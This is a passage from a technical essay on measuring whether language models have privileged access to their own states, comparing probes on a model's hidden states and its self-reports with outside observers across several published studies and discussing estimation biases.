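The two formulas can give completely different answers. Let $Y$ be the XOR of two coin tosses. The target has already computed $Y$ and stored it in its hidden states, while the observer sees only the two tosses. $\mathcal{V}$ contains small networks and $\mathcal{W}$ contains only linear predictors, so the gap is 1 bit. The first formula attributes the whole gap to computation, because a small network could have computed $Y$ from the tosses. The second attributes it all to evidence, because a linear predictor could have read $Y$ from the hidden states. Either more computation or more evidence would have closed the gap, so there is no fact about which one was really missing. A researcher who splits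 a gap should compute the split both ways.

The example also shows that the word "evidence" can mislead. If the observer has the prompt and the weights, the evidence part measures only how much it helps that someone else has already done the computation.

### Which part do the published definitions target?

Aoki and colleagues let the observer see only the model's input and output texts but put no limit on its computation, so their definition concerns evidence. The definition from Barez and colleagues also concerns evidence, since their observer has only an analysis of the model's behaviour.

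Song and colleagues limit the third party's computation and don't restrict it to texts, so their definition mainly concerns computation. It also fits the formula closely, because the target must beat *every* process within that limit, and $\mathcal{V}$-entropy likewise takes the best predictor in a family. The family has to exclude processes that run a copy of the target on the same question, or the reported gap could never be positive.

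Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compare the target with a stronger model that has the target's training data. Using a stronger model helps rule out computation as the source of the gap. If $\mathcal{W}$ contains everything in $\mathcal{V}$, the observer's evidence has at least as much usable information for $\mathcal{W}$ as for $\mathcal{V}$, so the computation part of the gap can't be positive and any remaining gap must come from evidence. Real models only approximate this containment, because a model that is better at most tasks may still be unable to imitate some of a weaker model's behavior.

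Li requires the two models to have equal resources, which keeps computation roughly fixed. The second model also sees the first model's inputs and outputs, so the main evidence it lacks is the first model's hidden states.

An experiment by the same researcher's team does nearly the opposite. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. In their main task, an explainer receives a vector of the kind found in the target's hidden states and describes the text that activates it. Every explainer gets the same vectors, so the evidence is the same for all of them. The comparison is $I_{\mathcal{V}}(S\to Y) - I_{\mathcal{W}}(S\to Y)$, where $\mathcal{V}$ contains the predictors that fine-tuning can produce from the target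 and $\mathcal{W}$ those it can produce from another model.

The target was Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues scored each description by how well it predicted where a vector would be active, on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation. For full hidden states, the target scored about 50 explaining its own, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 13. But the larger model uses longer hidden states, so it needed an extra layer to translate the target's vectors into its own format. When that layer was trained beforehand to line up the two models' hidden states, the larger model's score rose to 34, so translation accounted for more than half of the original difference. An earlier version of the target, Llama-3-8B, scored 49, so the advantage extends to close relatives of the target.

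This result is hard to attribute to a difference in computing power, because the model that did worse is almost nine times as large. With unlimited examples, the larger model could presumably learn to give any description that the smaller one can. It did worse because it had more to learn from the same training set. Usable information doesn't capture this because it ignores how hard the best predictor is to find, a limitation that Finzi and colleagues criticized. For the gap to describe experiments like this one, $\mathcal{W}$ has to be the set of predictors that a stated training method can find with a stated number of examples.

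### What would the observer gain from the hidden states?

The plain gap compares two rival predictors. Another approach is to measure how much the hidden states $S$ would add to the observer's evidence $E$. This is the conditional usable information $I_{\mathcal{V}}(S\to Y\mid E)$. It can't be negative, and when both sides use the same family, it exceeds the plain gap by the amount the observer's evidence would add to the hidden states.

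In the story example, suppose that both sides use the same family and that the probe and the observer make mistakes independently. They agree on 70% of the stories, and when they agree, they are right 96% of the time. When they disagree, the probe is right 75% of the time. Combining their predictions gives 0.601 bits. The hidden states therefore add 0.412 bits to the observer's 0.189, which is 0.070 more than the plain gap of 0.342.

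If the accuracies are swapped, so that the observer is right 90% of the time and the probe 75%, the plain gap is −0.342 bits, but the conditional form is still positive, at 0.070 bits. The negative gap means that the model doesn't have privileged access to how its stories end in the sense of the weakest of Alston's claims, that people are better than others at judging their own states. The positive conditional value means that its hidden states still contain information the observer lacks, which the phrase "privileged access" also covers.

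The trouble with the conditional form is that a positive score is easy to get. A second thermometer improves on the first even if it is worse, as long as its errors are different. By the same logic, almost any additional source might help the observer a little, including the hidden states of some unrelated model reading the same prompt. A fairer test would subtract what those other hidden states, $S'$, would add:

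$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S\to Y\mid E) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(S'\to Y\mid E)$$

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make a comparison much like this with reports instead of hidden states. A target model classifies a case, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the target will classify a similar patient. It always sees both descriptions and the target's first answer, and it makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. In the notation above, the descriptions and the first answer are $E$, the explanation is $R$, and the target's second answer is $Y$. The score is

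$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

which is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes. The counterpart in bits would be $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to Y\mid E)$ divided by $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid E)$.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced the target's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same first answer. The substitutes were nearly as useful. For Claude 4.5 models, the target's own explanations removed 30.2% of the errors and the substitutes removed 28.0%. Across five families, the advantage of the target's own explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. So most of the benefit here came from information that another model could also have given, and a small part was specific to the target.

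Some of that small part may come from the private reasoning that most of the targets write out before they answer, which their explanations can draw on. This is a difference in evidence that would disappear if the observer were shown the reasoning. The Gemma 3 models don't reason in this way, and their advantage was the smallest of the five, though still clearly above zero. Another limitation is that Mayne and colleagues prompted existing models to make the predictions without training them for the task, so the scores measure what those models got from the explanations rather than the most a predictor could get.

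### Why a report can beat a probe

In the story example, the hidden states had more usable information than the report. In other cases the report can have more, even though it comes from the hidden states.

Suppose a linear probe reads the tenth layer of a thirty-layer model, and that layer holds the two coin tosses from the XOR example. The probe extracts 0 bits about their XOR. If the next twenty layers compute the XOR and the model then states it correctly, the reported information is 1 bit and the "unreported" information is −1 bit. The later layers have made the information more usable, as decrypting a message does.

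To rule this out, the family has to be able to do whatever the model does next. Let $g$ be the function that turns the recorded hidden states into the report. If for every predictor $f$ that reads reports, $\mathcal{V}$ also contains the predictor that first applies $g$ and then $f$, then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid S) \le H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid R)$$

and the internal information is at least as large as the reported information. But $g$ is most of a language model, so no ordinary probe family qualifies. The recorded states also have to cover every position in the text, because attention in the later layers can draw on all of them.

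The difference grows further when a model reasons in writing before it reports, because the report can then depend on far more computation than went into any state recorded beforehand.

The choice of prompt also matters, because asking a question may lead the model to work out something that it wouldn't work out otherwise. For example, a researcher might record the hidden states while the model reads "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper", then get the report by asking whether such a story would end happily. The model may not work out the ending when it just starts writing. A researcher can check for missing information by giving the probe both the hidden states and the report. If the probe's loss falls, the report provides something that the probe didn't get from the hidden states alone.

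### A weak observer inflates the gap

Every figure so far has assumed the best predictor in each family, but a researcher has only the predictors that training produced. Ignoring sampling error, a trained predictor can't have a lower loss than the best one in its family, so each measured amount of usable information is a lower bound on the true amount.

A difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on anything. Let $\varepsilon_S$ be the extra loss of the trained probe compared with the best one, and $\varepsilon_E$ the extra loss of the trained observer. Neither can be negative, and the estimated gap is

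$$\hat{G}_{\text{internal}} = G_{\text{internal}} - \varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_E$$

The measured gap understates privileged access if the probe is badly trained and overstates it if the observer is. In the story example, suppose poor training leaves the observer with 70% accuracy when 75% was possible. Its information falls from 0.189 to 0.119 bits, so the reported gap rises from 0.089 to 0.159 bits even though the model hasn't changed.

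Pimentel and colleagues derived the same kind of error for Shannon information when they compared BERT with fastText. The error in their estimate is one Kullback–Leibler penalty minus another, and nobody can compute either penalty because the true probabilities are unknown. This error could make BERT's estimated advantage negative in some languages, and they had no remedy for it. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) makes the same point about any estimate that subtracts one trained model's loss from another's. In its experiments on artificial data, such estimates were close to the true value but could be too high or too low. For randomly paired news articles, which should share almost no information, the estimate was −2.38 bits.

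The gap is easier to estimate when the report is one word and the fact is yes-or-no. The best way to read the report is then a pair of probabilities, one for each answer, and a few hundred cases are enough to estimate them well. The only substantial training error left is the observer's, so the estimated reported gap is an upper bound on the true one. If an observer matches the model, there is therefore no reported gap for that family of observers. A positive gap could still shrink when someone trains a better observer.

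The other case is a family of linear predictors, where log loss has no false minima and standard training reliably finds the best fit to the sample. With linear predictors on both sides, sampling error is the main source of error in the internal gap. But the gap then shows only an advantage over linear observers, and few people would call information privileged just because a linear predictor couldn't find it.

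For larger networks, researchers usually check whether the observer was still improving. Binder and colleagues say they ruled out a shortage of training examples as the reason for their second model's lower accuracy. This kind of check can show that more data of the same sort wouldn't help, but it can't rule out that a different model or training method would.

Overconfidence is easier to correct. Suppose the observer is still right 75% of the time, but training has led it to report 95% confidence every time. Its loss is then 1.14 bits, more than the 1 bit it would lose by giving both answers 50%, and the gap appears to be 0.41 bits. Adjusting the observer's confidence on a separate set of cases brings the gap back to 0.089 bits.

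Leaving out the observer amounts to assuming that it has no information. Singh and colleagues found an example in an experiment that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had presented as evidence of introspection. The experiment used conflicts between what a model had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and a prompt that named Rome instead. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured the strength of each belief inside the model, sorted the measurements into three groups, and had the model predict the group from 30 labelled examples. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time about the strength of the learned belief, compared with 33% for random guessing. Singh and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the model's initial representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% of the time. The comparison wasn't equal, because the probe could learn from up to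 450 examples, but it shows that the two words alone can account for the model's score.

Another way to deal with the problem is to choose facts that the observer's evidence is unlikely to predict. In the experiment where models predicted labels computed from their own hidden states, some labels came from a probe for whether an action was morally wrong, which an observer can tell from the text of the prompt. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before they trained the probe, so that its readings still depended on the hidden states but no longer followed the meaning of the text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. When the reported information is close to zero, the reported gap can't be meaningfully positive, however good or bad the observer is.

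Aoki and colleagues used the same strategy to test whether models can *control* their hidden states. They told a model to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score, but didn't tell it that the score came from a probe measuring a feature of its hidden states, such as positive sentiment. Since the sentence never changed, the model couldn't raise the score just by writing something more cheerful. The effects across four models were small and inconsistent.

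Sampling error is the smallest of these difficulties when the gap is large enough to matter. A researcher can have both predictors forecast the same test cases, subtract their losses case by case, and average the differences. In the story example, with about 560 stories, the reported gap of 0.089 bits would be twice its standard error if the model and the observer make their mistakes independently.

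### What a researcher has to state

A figure such as "0.089 bits of privileged access" means little without the choices behind it:

- The fact, and the population of cases. Ashuach and colleagues found little or no advantage for a model's own hidden states across all their test questions, but a consistent one on factual questions where two models differed in whether they answered correctly.
- The layer, the positions in the text and the prompt that the hidden states came from. For a report, this means the exact question, whether the model could reason first, and whether the listener took its stated confidence at face value.
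- Everything the observer had, including any weights, transcripts or labelled examples, and the prompts it was allowed to run on the target.
- The two families, how much computation each could use, how many examples each learned from, and how hard anyone tried to improve the observer.
- Whether the gap is internal or reported, and plain or conditional.
- The loss of each family without evidence, if the gap is in bits. For a gap in accuracy or AUC, the predicted probabilities should be available so that others can work out the bits.

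## Do a model's own hidden states predict its errors better than another model's do?

The premium gap, which Ashuach and colleagues introduced, is the closest published measurement to the internal gap. The fact in question is whether a model's next answer will be correct, and the observer's evidence is another model's hidden states, $S'$, after it has read the same question. Both probes learn from the same record of the target's right and wrong answers. The comparison is

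$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S\to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(S'\to Y)$$

except that the researchers measured it in AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### All questions

The targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Three datasets test factual recall (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). Each model answered every question without random sampling. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They did this at every fifth layer, trained a linear probe on each, and averaged the probes' AUCs.

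They used each model's hidden states to predict that model's answers and the other two models' answers. They also tried a fourth observer, an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search and doesn't answer questions.

Across all the questions, there was no consistent gap. On factual questions, Gemma was the only model whose hidden states predicted its own answers better than every other model's did, by about 0.02. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' answers, so Gemma may just represent question difficulty more clearly. On mathematics, even the embedding model predicted the target's answers as well as the target's own hidden states did. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks gave similar results.

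Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached the same conclusion by fine-tuning whole models instead of training probes. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on about 10,000 exam questions to predict, from the question alone, whether each of the two would answer correctly. The AUCs on new questions were:

| Predictor | Qwen's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
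| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen is the better predictor of both models. We can cancel out this advantage by comparing the average score for self-prediction, 0.755, with the average for predicting the other model, 0.743. Self-prediction is ahead by about 0.01, and a smaller pair of models from the same families gives a similar figure. But this gap is no larger than the variation between runs. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.719 at predicting itself in one experiment and 0.730 in another.

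Subject knowledge helped a predictor more than being the model that gave the answers. When Xiao and colleagues also showed the predictors the answers, Qwen's AUC for predicting whether Llama's answers were correct rose to 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama itself. Qwen answers more questions correctly than Llama, so it is better at identifying Llama's mistakes.

### Questions on which the models disagree

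Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real gap. Two of their models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma's hidden states can therefore predict fairly well whether Llama will answer correctly by detecting whether Gemma will.

To remove this advantage, they scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. This left about 800 to 2,300 factual questions for each pair of models. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions. A probe trained only on disagreements could predict whether the target was right by detecting whether the other model was right and reversing the result.

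A gap now appeared for all three targets on all three factual datasets, with both kinds of probe. The researchers then added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a target and as a stronger outside source. The table shows the gaps with linear probes, first on all questions and then on disagreements:

| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 → 0.023 | 0.018 → 0.034 | 0.021 → 0.025 |
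| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 → 0.032 | 0.000 → 0.018 | −0.012 → 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 → 0.016 | −0.010 → 0.015 | −0.007 → 0.015 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.014 → 0.000 | −0.010 → 0.022 | −0.006 → 0.015 |

With the larger model included, the disagreement gaps for the original three targets remained statistically significant in seven of the nine cases. Qwen3-32B had significant gaps on two of the three datasets.

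Ashuach and colleagues summarise the gap as about 5%, meaning that a probe on the target's own hidden states covers about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe's AUC and a perfect score. If the outside probe scores 0.50 and the target's own probe scores 0.525, the share is 5% but the gap in AUC is 0.025. Neither the share nor the gap can be converted into bits.

The gap also depended on depth. In the early layers it was close to zero or slightly negative. It became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, then kept growing. Using each probe's best layer instead of the average raised the gaps for the original three models to between 0.03 and 0.08. Ashuach and colleagues think the signal comes from the model retrieving facts from its own memory, which builds up as the text passes through the layers.

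Mathematics showed no such pattern. On MATH, the gap stayed around zero at every depth. On GSM1K, the outside probes usually did better, although each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 problems. The researchers conclude that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect. Another possible reason is that the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and many of their errors may have arisen in that reasoning, after the probe took its reading.

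### How much of the gap could the selection create?

Restricting the test to disagreements removes the outside probe's advantage and can also make its evidence misleading, because on these questions the target is right exactly when the other model is wrong. If a probe has learned to predict Llama's success from signs that Gemma will answer correctly, those signs are useful on the full set, where the two models usually succeed together, but they predict the wrong result on the disagreements.

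A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones correctly, independently, so they are both right or both wrong on 82% of the questions. The target's hidden states contain only an estimate of difficulty that anyone could make by reading the question, and it is right 80% of the time. The other model's hidden states show perfectly whether that model will be right, but nothing else.

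| Probe | AUC on all questions | AUC on disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| On the target's hidden states | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| On the other model's hidden states | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In this example, the target has no private information and the outside probe is better overall, but the disagreement test gives a gap of 0.50 in the target's favour. The selection alone could therefore, in principle, produce a gap as small as 0.015 to 0.034.

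If we retrained both probes on the disagreements, the outside probe would reverse its signal and score 1.00. The outside evidence would then be perfect, and the target's hidden states would add no usable information. Ashuach and colleagues had good reason not to retrain the probes, but they therefore trained on one population and tested on another, so the gap they measured isn't the internal gap for either.

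Their own figures contain signs that the selection matters. The gaps and percentages together imply that, for the original three targets on factual disagreements, the outside probes scored about 0.48 to 0.56 and the targets' own probes about 0.50 to 0.57, all close to chance. For Gemma on HotpotQA and Llama on TriviaQA, the target's own probe scored about 0.50, so there is a gap only because the outside probe scored slightly below chance.

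By the same calculation, Llama's own probe scores about 0.38 on MATH, far worse than guessing. A likely reason is that problems a weaker model gets right and a stronger one gets wrong tend to be hard. The probe has learned to predict failure on hard problems, so it ranks the target's successes below its failures.

Ashuach and colleagues discuss one alternative explanation in an appendix. Disagreements tend to occur on questions near the edge of what the models know, and a model's own hidden states may be better suited to such questions. They reply that harder questions should hurt both probes equally, whereas the outside probes got much worse and the targets' own probes kept an advantage. This is a reasonable answer about difficulty, but it doesn't address the effect of selecting disagreements. If the outside probe's evidence is misleading on disagreements, its performance should fall more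 than that of the target's own probe.

The gap's growth with depth is also inconclusive. If every model's later hidden states predict that model's own success better than its earlier ones do, the disadvantage of relying on another model's success will also grow with depth.

Still, the selection alone can't create a gap. If all the models' hidden states contained the same, equally readable information, the probes would rank the questions identically and score the same on any selection of them. The factual result is therefore evidence that the models' hidden states differ in what a probe can read from them about correctness. It is weaker evidence that the target's hidden states contain something the others lack.

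### Testing without the selection

A conditional probe could use every question. Researchers would measure how much adding Llama's hidden states to Gemma's improves predictions of Llama's answers, then subtract the improvement gained by adding Qwen's instead. Without the subtraction, almost any extra source would seem to help.

In the made-up example, the target's rough estimate of difficulty would add about 0.04 bits to what the other model's hidden states provide. A third model with its own equally good estimate would also add 0.04 bits, so the difference between the two gains would correctly be zero. Ashuach and colleagues already have the hidden states and labels this test requires.

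Another method is to subtract the difficulty that models share. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It compares each model's accuracy on 11 kinds of task, such as counting objects and reading charts, with the average accuracy of other models. The difference shows where a model is unusually strong or weak, without discarding the questions on which models agree.

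They then had each model answer five questions of each kind and averaged the probability it gave to its own answers. After the same adjustment for shared difficulty, this average correlated at 0.26 with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Other models' probabilities didn't show the same relationship. This is good evidence of a signal specific to each model, although the signal appears in output probabilities, which some developers let outsiders see.

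A third approach is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which holds the question's difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with hidden states from early in a model's written reasoning. Once the baseline included question difficulty, the hidden states added little to predictions across different questions, but they could still be used to tell the right attempt from the wrong one on the same question. An average over many questions can therefore hide information about a particular attempt.

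### What the question gives away

An observer can predict many errors with a small model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used sBERT, a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer factual questions correctly. They chose such a small model because it can recognise a question's topic and type but stores very few facts.

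On the ParaRel dataset, the sBERT predictor had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for a probe on LLaMA's own hidden states. LLaMA did very well on some topics and very badly on others, so a predictor could often tell from the topic alone whether it would answer correctly. Mistakes in the answer key can also help an observer. If the key lists physics as Daniel Bernoulli's only field, it marks other correct answers as wrong, and a predictor can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

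When Seo and colleagues then tested both predictors on topics that hadn't appeared in training, the AUC fell to 0.58 for sBERT and 0.70 for the probe on LLaMA's hidden states. Most of the original performance above chance had come from the question, but the probe's advantage over sBERT roughly doubled, from 0.06 to about 0.13. Ashuach and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as a sign that there is little or no privileged information. But sBERT is a weak observer, and an observer that knew more facts might have closed some of the gap.

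A better-informed observer could predict errors partly from how famous the people and places in a question are. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of factual error. A model may wrongly give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it has learned a strong association between the two, which also lets it correctly answer that he studied there. Or it may name a city for someone it has no information about.

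To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's output by more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as associated with the name. They then tested how well different signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B:

| Signal | Errors without an association (AUC) | Errors from an association (AUC) |
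|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. They didn't test another model's hidden states, so their results don't measure a privileged-access gap directly. But any observer can get page views, which came within 0.06 of the probe on the errors that were easy to detect.

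Ashuach and colleagues found something similar when they replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. Probes on the target's hidden states kept about three quarters of their above-chance performance on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Much of what these probes detect may therefore be how familiar the names are, which will mostly be the same for models trained on similar text. The rest could be particular facts that one model learned and another didn't, which would fit a small gap for facts and none for mathematics.

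A probe trained to predict whether a model's answer is correct may also be detecting the model's opinion of that answer. Because this opinion usually matches the answer's actual correctness, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) looked at cases where they conflict. The probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Some of what looks like information about correctness may therefore be information about the model's own judgement. A model's hidden states might have a larger advantage over another model's in predicting that judgement than in predicting correctness.

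### Results differ between models

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared hidden states with simple programs that predict from the prompt whether a model will answer correctly. The strongest of these baselines used features such as the question's wording, length and subject, any year it mentions, and how difficult its writers expected it to be. On 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B improved prediction accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points over that baseline, which was within the variation between test runs.

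Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result on two other datasets. Its hidden states added 24.9 points on PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying fame, and 21.3 points on TriviaQA. Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states added 4.4 and 9.6 points. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

Llama also refused far more often, and refusals count as not correct, so its probe might have been detecting refusals. But about 83% of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left refusals out. The probe also kept 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common label when tested on a dataset it hadn't trained on. Kazei suggests Llama has this advantage because Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they tend to get confidently wrong, which might make them represent the limits of their knowledge more clearly. This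 explanation is a guess without a comparison between two versions of the same model that differ only in this training.

These figures don't measure a privileged-access gap as Ashuach and colleagues define it, because the observer is a program that counts words and other simple features. Another language model would be a much stronger observer and might have predicted Llama's errors nearly as well as Llama's own hidden states did. Nobody has reported that comparison for Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, where the gain over the prompt was largest.

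The results also depended on what the probes were predicting. When Kazei's probes predicted whether a model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B added 7.4 points over the best baseline, and those of Gemma 2 2B added 16.3. Kazei points out that the model itself decides whether to refuse, so its hidden states must encode that decision, but they needn't encode whether an answer is correct.

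## Does a model report on itself better than another model can?

Hidden states are useful to someone who can probe them, but most people can only ask the model questions, so the gap that matters to them is the gap in what the model reports. A model's advantage over another model may also be easier to find in predictions of its answers than in predictions of whether those answers will be correct, because the answers depend only on the model.

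### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to give the second character of the next word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Asking for a property of the answer prevents a model from succeeding by simply continuing the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

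The researchers fine-tuned each target on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, with the right answers. They fine-tuned a second model on equally many questions about the target, then tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had trained on:

| Predictor | Llama-3.1-70B's behaviour | GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Self-prediction was right 49% of the time on average and cross-prediction 34%. This 15-point advantage can't come from one model being the better predictor, because each model predicts the other less accurately than the other predicts itself. In a separate test, more data didn't help cross-prediction much. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 points.

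Binder and colleagues also tested whether models could predict how often they give each answer. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then when asked for the second character of its answer, it should give "a" 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, Llama's predictions of itself after training missed the true frequencies by 8.7 points on average, compared with 21.3 points for the model trained to predict Llama. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so neither model could have learned the frequencies directly from them.

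A target model might predict its own behaviour from a memorised description of itself. To test this, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about the model itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a memorised description, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often.

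The advantage disappeared on harder questions. No model did better than always guessing the most common answer when asked for the sentiment of a film review it would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of its own response. When asked whether Llama would change its answer if a user said "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The training also didn't consistently help on other tests of self-knowledge, or on tasks where a model has to coordinate with copies of itself. Self-simulation would produce this pattern, because a model can work out a one-word answer and identify its second letter within a forward pass, but can't write a whole review in one.

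Naphade and colleagues tested models on four tasks without fine-tuning them. The models had to predict a particular word in their upcoming answer, predict their choice in an ethical dilemma, pick out which of several paraphrased questions had produced a given response, and guess a secret word from clues they had written. On average, models did better on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021). The clue task contributes little to this difference, since nearly every model scored above 90% on it.

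When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to predict what it would decide about ethical dilemmas after reasoning at length, its immediate answers were much closer to its eventual decisions than when they asked it to decide at once. This doesn't establish an exception to the failure on long outputs, because it compares two prompts to the same model. It doesn't measure the gap between how well GPT-5.2 predicts itself and how well another model predicts it. Another model might have improved as much if told to predict the outcome of careful reasoning.

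Naphade and colleagues' explanation also suggests something other than self-knowledge. In Qwen3-32B, the request for a prediction spread the model's attention more evenly over the dilemma, which accounted for 23.9% of the shift in its answer in the case they analysed. They conjecture that the request makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly, as it would when reasoning in writing. If so, the model needn't examine itself for its answer to shift.

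### When the observer is nearly the same model

Any model resembles itself more than it resembles other models, so it might predict itself best without having any special access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) make this criticism of Binder and colleagues and propose a stricter test, in which a model must report on itself better than a nearly identical model can report on it.

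They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. The direct measure takes a pair of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and compares the probabilities that the model gives them:

$$\Delta\mathrm{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other measure, $\Delta\mathrm{Meta}$, comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities of its two possible replies. If model $A$ has privileged access to its own probabilities, its $\Delta\mathrm{Meta}$ should correlate more strongly with its own direct measure than with model $B$'s, even when $A$ and $B$ are very similar.

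The 21 open models in the study ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some were twins that differed only in the random numbers training started from. On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's replies predicted its twin's probabilities about as well as its own. Once the analysis adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's replies predicted its own probabilities slightly worse than expected. The result was the same in a second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, even when the text was a random string of words and there was no right answer for all the models to agree on.

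The correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. The replies were mostly right about grammar but gave little information about the probabilities of the model that produced them. The result therefore shows both that twins are interchangeable and that there was little self-report for a twin to match.

This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' main result, because Song, Mahowald and Hu tested models without fine-tuning, and Binder's models were also close to the baseline before fine-tuning. GPT-4o, for example, predicted itself with 32.6% accuracy, only slightly better than always giving the most common answer. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to use an advantage they already had. However, Binder and colleagues compared models from different families or generations, and a closely related model with the same training might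 have predicted the target nearly as well.

The gap definition can cover both tests, since the sibling is another observer, but it requires choosing which observer to use. If the observer behaves almost exactly like the target, only the few facts on which they differ can produce a gap. Using an unrelated model instead makes everything the target shares with its siblings count as private.

### Explaining one's own internals

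Li and colleagues' experiments with explainer models provide direct evidence about siblings. In the main task, where an explainer describes what activates a vector, the training vectors were features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the target's hidden states, and each already had a description. For features that the explainers hadn't seen, another language model judged how well each new description matched the existing one, with 100 as a perfect score. The target was always Llama-3.1-8B:

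| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model after further training | 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned with the target beforehand | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |

The target beats Qwen by about six points, but its two siblings do at least as well as it does, and the differences among the three are within the margin of error. There is therefore no gap if the siblings count as outside observers. Counting them as part of the target instead would make "self" mean a family of models with similar hidden states, which isn't what self-knowledge means in a person.

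The explainer called "the target itself" is a copy of the target that Li and colleagues fine-tuned to produce the descriptions while the original stayed fixed. They acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. They think an explainer does well when its hidden states resemble the target's. Using the same model is the usual way to get that resemblance.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. When Li and colleagues instead scored the same descriptions by how well they predicted activity, the aligned 70B model got 45.2 and the target 45.1. The target had a clear lead on full hidden states. The best outside observer there was the copying method, which scored 38.9, ahead of even the aligned 70B model but about 11 points behind the target. Qwen scored 21.1, so comparing the target with Qwen alone would have suggested a gap of 29 points.

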